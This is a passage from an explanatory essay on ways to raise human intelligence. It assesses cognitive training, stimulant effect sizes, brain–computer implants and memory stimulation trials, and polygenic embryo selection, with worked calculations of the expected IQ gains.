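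Later meta-analyses, including those by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme and by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, cast doubt on far transfer. *Unraveling the Link Between n‐Back Working Memory and Algebraic Ability in Adolescents* reports that adolescents who did well on n-back tasks also tended to do well at algebra, but training them on the n-back did not improve their algebra. The paper suggests that practice makes people more efficient at the task without increasing the capacity that algebra draws on. For instance, someone who learns to group digits into familiar dates can repeat longer strings of digits but has no more working memory for solving an equation.

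Practice at one task improves another more reliably when the two are more alike. In *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 55 studies with 3,492 participants, mainly to test whether practice at n-back and similar tasks improves list recall more than practice at list recall improves n-back performance. Both are working-memory tasks, so this transfer is much more modest than the kind claimed in 2008.

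Some studies have still found benefits from mental training. *Executive attention training effects in children aged 4 and 6 years* reports a weak gain in pattern reasoning after attention training. *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* reports that training improved older adults' memory for intentions, such as remembering to buy pens, which is useful but very different from better reasoning. But *Executive Function and Transfer Effect Training in Children*, a pilot study of schoolchildren, found no gain on pattern puzzles.

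Early gains may also fade. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* pooled five trials with 397 people who had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking short of dementia. At least 12 weeks after training ended, the effect on tasks unlike those trained was 0.02 (interval −0.26 to 0.29), so a small lasting benefit remains possible. The participants had more room to improve than healthy adults because they had already lost some ability.

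Schooling has a better record. The gains given earlier, one to five IQ points for an extra year, come from a 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob. A school year has many hundreds of hours of lessons, while half the training programmes in the studies that Fu and colleagues collected lasted seven hours or less. The evidence is mixed on whether memory training fails because people do too little of it. According to Fu and colleagues, an early meta-analysis found more transfer after more training, but later ones found little or no benefit from extra training, except perhaps on the most similar tasks.

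School also teaches many things, several of which appear in IQ tests. A child who learns new words will do better on a vocabulary test without any far transfer. This fits the earlier finding that education improves particular skills rather than *g*.

### What an effect size means in IQ points

Methylphenidate's overall effect of 0.21 standard deviations equals about three IQ points, since one standard deviation is 15 points. Comparing this directly with the two points gained from an extra year of basic schooling is unfair to schooling, although the drug takes only an hour or two to work.

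The main problem with converting a gain on one test directly into IQ points is that an IQ score combines many tests. If a drug raises recall by 0.43 standard deviations, as methylphenidate did, direct conversion gives more than six IQ points. But on an IQ test made of ten equally weighted parts that correlate with one another at 0.4, the total score rises by only about one point if recall is one of the parts and the others don't change. Direct conversion would be fair, or even too low, if the drug raised all ten parts equally, but no stimulant trial described here has shown that.

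Abilities probably also vary less among trial participants than in the whole population, because trials mostly recruit students and other young adults. If participants' IQs have a standard deviation of 12 rather than the IQ scale's 15, an effect of 0.21 standard deviations is about two and a half points rather than three.

Nearly all the drug results come from tests taken a few hours after a single dose, and the benefit probably disappears when the drug wears off. The two-point gain from schooling, by contrast, is present on any ordinary day. Keeping a three-point gain from methylphenidate all year would mean taking it all year, and single-dose trials cannot show whether the effect would survive daily use. Missing null results and extra effort also inflate the three-point figure. A more realistic estimate for drugs is one or two points for a rested adult, for part of a day.

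### Proposals without a trial

People can already get all of these treatments, some with a prescription, so waiting will not make their effects larger. Strongly amplifying adult intelligence would require methods that nobody has tried for this purpose. One is editing genes in the adult brain, and tsvibt describes two others.

One approach is to find signalling molecules that switch whole systems in the brain on or off. Hormones work this way in the rest of the body, where a single substance can set off many coordinated changes. A suitable molecule might return an adult brain to the state in which children learn easily, or involve more of the brain in problem-solving. tsvibt says he hasn't looked into the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. The side effects are unknown, and adults may be permanently unable to learn like children if their brains have removed the long connections needed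 to do so.

Algernon's law counts against this idea, as it does against any drug that strengthens an existing signal. The hidden drawback might be that adults need stable brains to keep what they have learned. The idea can't be tested yet because no one has identified the molecule.

The other proposal is to grow more than 100 million neurons in a laboratory and transplant them into the brain. Surgeons have tried smaller transplants to treat brain damage, and there is some evidence that clumps of human brain tissue can connect with the brains of mice. But nobody knows how to grow neurons of high enough quality, the operation would be complicated and risky, and the new cells might not arrange themselves usefully.

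Adding neurons also probably wouldn't help much. A human brain has about 86 billion, so a transplant of 100 million would add only about 0.1%. Even a standard deviation of extra brain size, a far bigger difference, is associated with only about six more IQ points. tsvibt also suggests that problem-solving may depend less on the number of neurons than on communication between distant parts of the brain. If so, the brain would need better connections rather than the extra cells a transplant provides.

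## Human trials of brain implants

Electrodes could in principle supply better connections, and they have already been implanted in people. Almost everyone who has received an experimental implant was paralysed or had epilepsy, and with the implants many of them have regained some ability to use a computer or produce speech. Researchers have not shown that an implant improves reasoning in a healthy person.

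### How an implant reads the brain

When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second, and a nearby electrode can detect the change. *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* explains that these signals are useful because single neurons in the brain's motor areas respond to particular intended movements, even after the muscles no longer respond. ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis) is a disease that gradually destroys the neurons that control muscles.

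Suppose one neuron fires 30 times a second when a woman tries to move her hand right and 10 times when she tries to move it left, while a second neuron does the reverse. If software counts 28 and 12, she is probably trying to move right, so it should move the cursor right. Real systems combine hundreds of noisier signals. The program that translates firing into movement is called a decoder. To train it, researchers ask the person to imagine following a target on a screen, so they know what she intended at each moment. The decoder then learns which patterns of firing go with which intention.

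The American research project BrainGate first tested its brain implant in people in 2004. The implant was a square of 100 silicon needles, 96 of them active. The first patient reached 73–95% of the targets on his screen, taking an average of 2.5 seconds each, and could open e-mail, according to *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review of such trials.

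Elon Musk's company Neuralink uses flexible threads instead of needles. As Vance describes in *The Merge*, a surgeon removes a circle of skull and a robot sews the threads into the motor cortex. According to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026), the implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads. It sends its signals wirelessly.

Writing information into the brain is harder than reading it. A decoder can learn to read brain signals from enough examples, even if nobody understands the brain. The user also sees every mistake and can correct for it. Writing requires knowing which neurons should fire and when, and current from one electrode tends to activate many neighbouring neurons at once.

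Writing information into the brain works best where the brain has an orderly map, and nobody has a comparable map for the steps of an argument. A cochlear implant can use the inner ear's layout, in which different places respond to different pitches. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported in 2021 that a paralysed man using a robotic arm moved objects in about half the time (10 seconds instead of 21) when electrodes in the touch area of his brain let him feel the hand's grip. Neuralink's planned implant for blind people, Blindsight, would stimulate the visual cortex, which has a rough map of the visual field. Blindsight's first images are still expected to resemble early Atari graphics, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

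### Results in paralysed people

Neuralink implanted its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later. Tesla Mag, a French site that compiles the company's announcements, reports that several participants reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the average range for able-bodied people using a mouse, and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. It also reports that some participants typed up to 40 words a minute by assigning letters to ten imagined fingers.

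A bit here is the same unit that Ashby used for his plumber and telephone directory. Picking one square from a grid of about 1,000 takes 10 bits, so 10 bits per second is roughly one correct square every second. That is a great improvement for someone who used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth, but a healthy person would gain nothing because she can already do it by hand.

The signal can also deteriorate. In a chart from Neuralink (2024), Arbaugh's best daily score rose from about 4 bits per second to 8, fell to 2, and gradually returned to about 8. Some of his threads had pulled out of the brain. The company says that after it changed its methods, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that it has recorded no serious adverse event caused by the device.

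The company reported these figures about its own product. University groups have reported slower typing but documented their results better. In a 2026 *Nature Neuroscience* paper by Jude and colleagues, as described by Smithsonian magazine, two paralysed people typed on a virtual keyboard by attempting 30 different finger movements.

Speech implants work in much the same way, with electrodes on or in the brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and larynx. The decoder first identifies the speech sounds a person is trying to make, then uses a language model to find the most likely words. Two groups, led by Francis Willett and Sean Metzger, reported fast speech implants in 2023. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported a slower but much more accurate one in 2024.

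| Study | People | Method | Words per minute | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jude and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | Attempted finger movements | 22 and about 9 | 95% and 81% |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | Attempted speech | 62 | 76% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | Attempted speech | 78 | 75% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 1 | Attempted speech | about 32 | 97.5% |

At 75% accuracy, one word in four is wrong, which makes conversation tiring. All three speech systems were also slower than ordinary speech. Neuralink's speech trial, VOICE, aims for 140 words a minute, a conversational speed. The Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, in *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε!* (2026), describes how Neuralink trained the decoder for its second participant, Kenneth Shock, who has ALS. He began by saying sentences aloud, then mouthed them silently, and finally only imagined saying them. A computer spoke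 the decoded words in a synthetic version of his voice. The company acknowledged that speed and accuracy still needed to improve. Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, notes that peer-reviewed data are still to come.

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial called LINK, in people with ALS. A pivotal trial collects the evidence on safety and benefit that a regulator needs to decide whether a company can sell a device. By then Neuralink had more than 30 participants, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant, and that even a successful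 trial would not guarantee approval. Neuralink did not announce how many people would take part or when the trial would end.

### The other companies

Neuralink's rivals differ mostly in how far their implants go into the brain. Synchron threads its implant through a blood vessel, without opening the skull. However, the vessel wall separates the electrodes from individual neurons, which limits how much neural activity they can record. In June 2026, Synchron was preparing a pivotal trial, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026).

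Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the surface of the brain. Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears Precision Neuroscience’s minimally invasive brain-computer interface implant* reports that the FDA cleared the film for up to 30 days of use. Precision had tested it in 37 patients, mostly for short periods during brain surgery. The clearance lets the company sell the film as a surgical mapping tool, but not as a permanent link to a computer.

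Several Chinese groups have also implanted devices in people to restore lost abilities. A device from Tsinghua University has eight electrodes that rest on the membrane covering the brain, and it lets a paralysed user close a robotic glove. In Shanghai, the company StairMed put flexible electrodes into the brain of a man who had lost all four limbs, and he learned to play chess and racing games on a computer.

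Paradromics says in *Think Fast* that its implant transfers over 200 bits per second, more than 20 times the rate first reported for Neuralink's. It measured this rate in sheep, two of which averaged 202 and 230 bits per second (Paradromics, 2026). The researchers played sounds to the animals and worked out from their brain activity which sounds they had heard. This is a fair test of how much the electrodes can detect, but it does not show that a person could deliberately send 200 bits per second.

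Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, has raised $252 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. It intends to use ultrasound instead of electrodes, hoping to reach far more neurons. Inc. Russia quotes its aim of interacting with billions of neurons, first to restore lost functions and eventually to extend perception and creativity. This is the most ambitious aim of any of these companies, but Merge Labs has the fewest results in people.

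### Stimulation and memory

Experiments with hospitalized epilepsy patients have come closest to achieving enhancement with electrodes. Before some operations, surgeons place electrodes deep in patients' brains for a week or two to find where the seizures begin. The patients are awake during this period, and many agree to do memory tests while researchers stimulate their brains through the same electrodes.

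In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues tried to strengthen the brain's own code for a memory. They recorded from two neighbouring parts of the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories, while patients memorised images. For each patient, they built a mathematical model that used the firing in the first part to predict how the second would fire when the patient went on to remember the image correctly. They then stimulated the second part with the predicted pattern as the patient studied new images. In this pilot study of eight patients, short-term memory improved by 37%, and recognition after a longer delay by 35%.

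In 2018, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues had 25 patients learn lists of words while software learned to tell from their brain activity when a word was unlikely to be remembered. On later lists, the software triggered a brief pulse to the side of the brain (the lateral temporal cortex) whenever it detected such a moment. Patients recalled about 15% more words. With that improvement, someone who normally remembers four words out of twelve would remember 4.6 on average.

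Both designs compared patients with themselves, which makes small studies more informative. But percentages of a person's own baseline are not effect sizes and can't be converted into IQ points. Many people with this kind of epilepsy also have impaired memories, so they have more room for improvement than healthy people. Ezzyat's method intervenes only when the brain is doing badly, so it would bring people closer to their own best performance without raising it.

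Stimulation can also impair memory. In 2016 Joshua Jacobs and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus or an adjacent region in 49 patients, without timing the pulses to the brain's state, and the patients' memory got worse. In 2024 Brent Roeder and colleagues published a larger follow-up to Hampson's study, which tested 14 patients with patterns meant to help them remember a category of image, such as animals or tools. Performance changed significantly in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, and roughly a third of those changes were declines. Results were better in patients with poor memories who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

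Other later studies have moved closer to treatment. In 2023, Michael Kahana and colleagues applied Ezzyat's method to eight people with brain injuries and found a 19% gain in recall. The same year, Nicholas Schiff and colleagues reported on five people with lasting problems after a brain injury, who received permanent electrodes in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. On average, they became 32% faster at a test that involves joining numbers and letters in alternating order. The test requires attention and mental flexibility, so it is closer to general ability than list recall is. However, people improve at it considerably with practice, and results from five injured people cannot show how the electrodes would affect someone whose thalamus works properly.

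### From a thousand electrodes to a million

A thousand electrodes sample a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. One author guesses that strongly amplifying intelligence would take about a million electrodes, but no experiment supports that number over ten thousand or a hundred million. Going from 1,024 electrodes to about a million would take ten doublings.

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed five decades of studies and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at the same time had doubled about every seven years. Later counts suggest somewhat faster growth. The number of electrodes in human implants rose from 96 in BrainGate's device in mid-2004 to 1,024 in Neuralink's in January 2024, an average of one doubling every 5.7 years.

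| Doubling time | Basis | Date of a million electrodes, starting in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | Stevenson and Kording's count of neurons | 2096 |
| 5.7 years | Human implants, 2004 to 2024 | about 2083 |
| 2.4 years | Rate needed | end of 2050 |

Progress would therefore have to be more than twice as fast as it has been, which is possible. Neuralink plans to go from 1,000 electrodes to 3,000. If the larger implant reached its first patient in early 2027, the number of electrodes would have doubled about every two years since Arbaugh's operation. At that rate, it would reach a million in the mid-2040s. But this estimate relies on a single planned upgrade by one company. In January 2026 Musk said an implant with three times the capability would be ready later in the year, but Tesla Mag's list of the company's announcements up to 30 October does not include one.

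Adding electrodes also creates new engineering problems. Neuralink's implant now has 16 electrodes on each thread, so a million electrodes would need more than 60,000 threads. If the implant took 20,000 10-bit samples a second from each electrode, it would have to handle 200 gigabits a second inside the skull without heating the surrounding tissue. Neuralink could put more electrodes on each thread and discard most of the raw signal on the chip, as it already does on a smaller scale.

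A technique that doesn't use electrodes might not follow this trend. Researchers have used special microscopes to record around a million neurons at once in mice, but they had to genetically alter the neurons to light up and replace part of the skull with a window. Merge Labs hopes to use ultrasound, which would be less drastic. If ultrasound works at the level of individual neurons, past growth in electrode counts will be a poor guide to future progress. Otherwise, the company will be no closer to recording a million neurons than its competitors.

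### Would a faster link make anyone more intelligent?

Musk argues that implants would help healthy people keep up with AI by letting them exchange data with computers faster. People read quickly but type and speak slowly, while computers exchange data millions of times faster. According to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026), he expects implants to end up "augmenting intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he suggested that they might carry a megabit per second within five years.

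In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that the bottleneck is inside the brain. They estimated how much information people express in many activities. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is about 10 bits per second. Playing video games and solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded give similar figures. The senses take in about a billion bits per second. If the brain reduces this to about ten bits per second of deliberate choice, a faster connection to a computer would have little extra information to transmit.

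Musk's figure of a megabit per second would amount to two novels every second, assuming about 500,000 characters per novel and one bit per character. Nobody composes that fast, even with an implant.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that Zheng and Meister left out much of what the brain does, since it processes far more than 10 bits per second when it keeps a walking body balanced or guides a hand around an obstacle. An implant might also pick up things that people are slow to put into words, such as the shape of an imagined machine part. These are good answers to the claim that an implant could get only 10 bits per second from the brain. They don't apply as well to reasoning, because choosing what to try next in a proof seems to be the kind of deliberate choice that is slow.

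In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised a different objection to implants that send information into the brain. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. Someone who wants to consult an encyclopedia can look at a screen. Understanding an article takes longer than calling it up, and an implant would not shorten that time unless it could do some of the understanding.

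tsvibt's preferred use of electrodes avoids both objections. Linking distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, would not require anybody to express a thought in words or an engineer to work out the code. The brain would have to learn to use the link. There is a natural precedent in the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and people with cochlear implants do learn over months to make sense of strange signals. But the two halves grow up together, while an adult would be getting a connection 200 times thinner (even with a million electrodes) between regions that had long since settled into their own ways of working. It might make no difference, or it might act as noise. This seems the most promising route to strong amplification by implant, and nobody has tried it in people.

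No one knows of a signal that improves reasoning. The memory studies had a target because researchers can see what brain activity looks like when someone is about to remember a word. For reasoning, they would need to identify the brain activity that precedes a good idea, but good ideas are rarer and much harder to produce on request in a hospital.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, makes a more theoretical argument that linking a brain to a machine will not be enough to keep up with AI. In the model, the machine can grow without limit, but any decision that counts as the person's own must pass through the brain, whose capacity is fixed, so AI eventually outgrows the pair. This is weak support because the paper assumes the fixed capacity and has no data. It does identify a real ambiguity about what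 counts as enhancing a person's intelligence. If a chip did the thinking and the brain just received the answer, the person would be like the student with the chatbot, but with a faster connection.

### Damage, wear and the healthy user

The risks of surgery are harder to justify for people who are not ill. Electrodes tear small blood vessels when inserted, and scar tissue can form around the electrodes and weaken the signal. The longest safety record comes from BrainGate. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* covers 14 people who had implants between 2004 and 2021, for a total of 12,203 days. They had 68 adverse events related to the device, or about two per person for each year of use. Six were serious, but none caused death or lasting disability or required removing the implant. The most common problem was skin irritation around the plug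 in the scalp, a part that newer wireless implants do not have.

The electrodes last longer than many people feared. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn et al., *Nature Medicine*, November 2026) found that most of the arrays in 14 people could still decode intended movement, for up to 7.3 years. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders et al., 2024) describes a person with ALS who used an implant at home for seven years, until control became unreliable. The device still worked, but the person's brain signals had weakened.

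These risks may be well worth taking for a person who can't speak. A 25-year-old programmer would take the same risks, and probably need a replacement operation every decade or so, to move a cursor about as fast as she already can with a mouse. Less invasive designs reduce the risk, but so far they tend to get less information out of the brain.

Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, nevertheless said in Seoul in 2025 that someone "otherwise healthy" would receive an implant in about three to four years, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* (2026) gives the company's target as 2030. The FDA's current permissions cover only experimental use in people with serious conditions, so the company would need a new permission or a country with looser rules. Musk added in October 2026 that within a few years the implant would outpace the fastest human speech and typing. Neither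 target includes a test of reasoning. Implanting a healthy volunteer in 2030 could show that a regulator will allow the operation and that the link is fast, without improving the volunteer's score on a reasoning test such as Raven's matrices.

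## Genetic studies and the prospects of embryo selection and editing

Genetic selection requires much less understanding of the brain than improving reasoning with an implant, for which engineers would first have to work out which signals help a brain to think. Researchers can compare the DNA of people with high and low test scores, then look for embryos that carry more of the high scorers' variants, without knowing what those variants do. American companies already sell this service to IVF patients, and the expected gain is a few IQ points. Much larger gains would require lab-grown eggs and sperm or editing many genes at once, and neither method has yet produced a child.

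### From DNA to a polygenic score

Any two people's DNA is almost identical, but at millions of places some people carry one chemical letter and some another. In a genome-wide association study, researchers collect DNA and test scores from hundreds of thousands of people. At each place, they count how many copies of a particular letter each person has (none, one or two, since everyone inherits one set of chromosomes from each parent) and calculate how much the average test score changes with each extra copy. The change is usually a small fraction of an IQ point, so the studies have to be large to detect it.

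A polygenic score adds up these small effects. Suppose three DNA letters are associated with changes of +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 IQ points per copy. An embryo with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores (2 × 0.3) − 0.2 = 0.4 points. Real scores add up thousands or even millions of places in the genome.

Researchers judge a polygenic score by how much of the variance in IQ it explains among people who were not in the original study. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, so a score that explains 10% of the variance has a correlation of 0.32. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, put the variance explained at about 5% for scores built from around 300,000 people.

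Most of the DNA letters in a score are probably only markers, which don't affect intelligence themselves. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a study often picks up a letter that merely sits near one that does. This is a minor problem for choosing between embryos, since each embryo inherits the whole block, but a serious one for editing, because changing a marker would have no effect.

### Why siblings are harder to tell apart than strangers

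Embryos from one couple are siblings, and siblings differ less than strangers do. The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that only half of the genetic variance in a population lies within families. The other half lies between couples, so a couple cannot make use of it by choosing among their own embryos.

A score may also predict less than it seems to because it partly measures upbringing. Parents who carry many favourable variants tend to have more schooling and more books at home, and their children benefit from that home as well as inheriting variants. In a study of unrelated people, some of the effect of the home therefore looks like an effect of the variants. Two embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so that part of the score doesn't help predict which of them would do better.

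Researchers can remove most of this error by testing the score on pairs of adult siblings. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a recent score explained 4.9% of the variance in IQ in such tests. Using a large sibling study from 2022, the post estimates that any score of this kind could explain at most 14%. The estimated maximum for years of schooling is only 4%, which suggests that much of the apparent genetic effect on schooling comes from family circumstances.

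### The expected gain from choosing an embryo

The gain from embryo selection depends on the number of embryos and the spread of their scores. If a score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ, its predictions across the population have a standard deviation of 15 × √R² points. Among siblings, the predictions have half the variance, so their standard deviation is 15 × √(R²/2) points.

The best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average by a known amount. With a standard deviation of 1, the highest of five draws is on average 1.16 above the mean, the highest of ten 1.54, and the highest of a thousand 3.24. Calling this number m(n) for n embryos, the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is:

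gain = 15 × m(n) × √(R²/2)

If R² is 10%, the square root of R²/2 is 0.224, so selecting the best of five embryos gives an expected gain of 15 × 1.16 × 0.224, or 3.9 IQ points, and selecting the best of ten gives 5.2. The R² used should come from comparisons between siblings, which exclude the contribution of upbringing.

This calculation assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but many embryos fail to implant or are miscarried. Parents would then use the next-best embryo, and so on. If each embryo has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, the expected gain from five embryos falls by more than 40%.

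| Variance explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 5, half fail | Best of 10, half fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

Even these reduced figures may be too high. The online analysis *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled two real groups of IVF patients, accounting for eggs lost at each stage, and found gains of 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points using the polygenic scores available in 2016. Many IVF patients are in their late thirties or older and have only one or two usable embryos to choose from. A younger couple who used IVF only for selection would gain more.

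Under this formula, quadrupling the variance explained doubles the gain. Going from ten embryos to a thousand also roughly doubles it, but no woman could supply that many eggs.

For any one child, the average gain is small compared with the variation that the score does not predict. Karavani and colleagues consider average parents who choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but 95% of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about one in four would still be below average. They also tested the method on 28 families with nearly ten grown children each, using height because it is easier to predict. In most families, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

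### Estimates and advertisements

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but not drastic effects over the following 50 years. Their table of possible gains, which Bostrom reprinted in *Superintelligence*, gives 11.5 IQ points for selecting the best of ten embryos. Much lower estimates, often presented as if they contradicted this figure, use the same method. The 11.5-point figure is higher because it assumes a polygenic score that captures half of all the variance in IQ, far more than any existing score does.

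| Estimate for the best of ten embryos | Gain in IQ points | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | about 3 | 4.3% |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | 6 at most | 14% |
| Nucleus Genomics | about 7 | 19% |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 9 at most | 33% |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 11.5 at most | 50% |

Three American companies dominate the embryo-testing market. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Orchid calculates only health risks, Herasight adds traits including height and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics extends this to eye colour, baldness and left-handedness. Orchid's website lists twelve diseases, from Alzheimer's to hypothyroidism, but no intelligence score. One Nucleus customer paid about $10,000, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

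According to the blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Herasight claimed a gain of six to nine IQ points at its launch, depending on the number of embryos. The company has published tests of its score on siblings but keeps the formula secret, so outsiders can't check how much variance the score explains.

Nucleus advertised a larger number in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) quotes Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, as saying that the company's new model can "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". That figure, 14.3 before rounding, is the expected gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the score would get an average embryo, so the gain is half as large, according to the company's white paper.

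The arithmetic behind the remaining seven points is correct, since putting 19% into the formula gives 7.1 points for ten embryos and 5.4 for five, as in the white paper. The 19% itself is doubtful. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a research database, using their results on a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. It then adjusted the result upwards because short tests are unreliable. In 2020 Chloe Fawns-Ritchie and Ian Deary found that when people took this test twice, their results correlated at only about 0.61. If Nucleus used a figure like that, the score explained about 12% of the variance before the adjustment, which would give a gain of about 5.6 points from ten embryos.

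Some adjustment is reasonable, since a child's genes affect her ability but not her luck on the day of a test. However, the adjusted figure may overstate the gain in general intelligence, because a person can be reliably good at short verbal and numerical puzzles without being equally good at everything else. If the tests in the 2022 sibling study were equally unreliable, the same correction would also raise the 14% ceiling to about 23%. Nucleus's claim would then be possible, though suspiciously close to the maximum.

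### Independent checks

One week before Nucleus announced its model, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying that it can tell which embryo will be the smartest. Freedom Bunker reports that Nucleus said it would appeal. A score can give a worthwhile average gain and still be bad at picking the smartest embryo. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so about half of the variance lies within families. On that assumption, the higher-scoring of two siblings would have the higher IQ 64% of the time if Nucleus's score explains 19% of the variance, as the company claims, and 57% of the time if it explains 5%, compared with 50% by chance.

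Researchers have begun to examine genetic scores in real embryos, though for diseases rather than intelligence. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* examined breast cancer scores in embryos from couples already testing for serious inherited conditions. The scores usually differed only modestly between embryos. Choosing by score instead of the usual quality grade changed the chosen embryo's rank by only about 10 to 12 points, and the study does not support using such scores on their own. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not use polygenic screening yet, and the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* lists similar warnings from other professional societies.

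Nobody has measured the intelligence of children who were selected as embryos using a polygenic score for IQ. The first baby selected by any polygenic score was born in 2020, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. Detecting a gain of three IQ points, or 0.2 standard deviations, would require about 400 selected children and 400 others, all old enough for reliable testing. Such a study is very unlikely to produce results before the mid-2030s. Until then, the evidence will come from naturally conceived siblings. This is decent evidence because embryos from the same parents differ from one another in the same way that siblings do.

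However, it applies mainly to families of European ancestry. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* notes that scores predict best in populations like the one in the original study. Ancestral groups differ in which DNA variants tend to occur near each other, so a marker that works in one group may point to the wrong stretch of DNA in another.

### Selecting more than once

Selecting among ordinary embryos can't greatly increase intelligence, because a couple has too few of them and the good and bad variants in each mostly cancel out. More eggs would help a little. With 500 embryos and a genetic score that explains 10% of the variance in intelligence, the expected gain would be about ten IQ points, twice the gain from ten embryos.

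Selecting earlier, before the variants cancel out, would help more. Each parent has 23 pairs of chromosomes and passes on a random mixture from each pair. If a laboratory could read both chromosomes in every pair and pass on the one with the better score, the resulting embryo would be about 3.6 standard deviations above average on the score, compared with 1.1 for the best of ten ordinary embryos. This estimate ignores the exchange of pieces between paired chromosomes. With a score that explains 10% of the variation in IQ, the gain would be about 17 IQ points. Nobody can yet assemble a human egg or sperm from chosen chromosomes, and reading a sperm cell's DNA normally destroys the cell.

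The most powerful form of selection repeats the process. Scientists would make eggs and sperm from stem cells, fertilise the eggs, and score the embryos. They would then turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm and begin again. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, calls this iterated embryo selection and says the institute first described it in 2009. It suggests that only this method and brain emulation might raise human intelligence enough to affect the outcome of AGI development.

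Choosing the best of ten adds about 1.1 standard deviations to the score in each round, so ten standard deviations would take at least nine rounds, and more in practice because selection reduces variation. The cells would also have to come from many donors, because repeatedly crossing one couple's embryos with one another would cause severe inbreeding. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses that a programme would cost between $1 million and $100 million. At that price, many parents would have to share one line of embryos, and the children would hardly resemble them.

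tsvibt prefers a variant that skips the embryos. Meiosis is the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes to make eggs and sperm. If scientists could induce it in cells that go on growing in a dish, they could pick the best half-sets, fuse them in pairs and repeat. tsvibt estimates very roughly that this would give more than ten standard deviations of selection for $100,000 in a few months. The estimate depends on a technique that does not exist yet.

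### Would ten standard deviations of selection add 50 IQ points?

tsvibt argues that it would. A score that explains more than 12% of the variance has a correlation with IQ of at least a third, so moving the score by ten standard deviations should move IQ by at least 3.3, or 50 points. This is the right way to convert one into the other, and 12% taken exactly gives 52 points. But 12% is a figure for unrelated people, and selection changes only what the genes themselves do.

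| Variance explained between siblings | Gain from ten standard deviations of selection |
|---|---|
| 4.9% | 33 points |
| 10% | 47 points |
| 12% | 52 points |
| 19% | 65 points |

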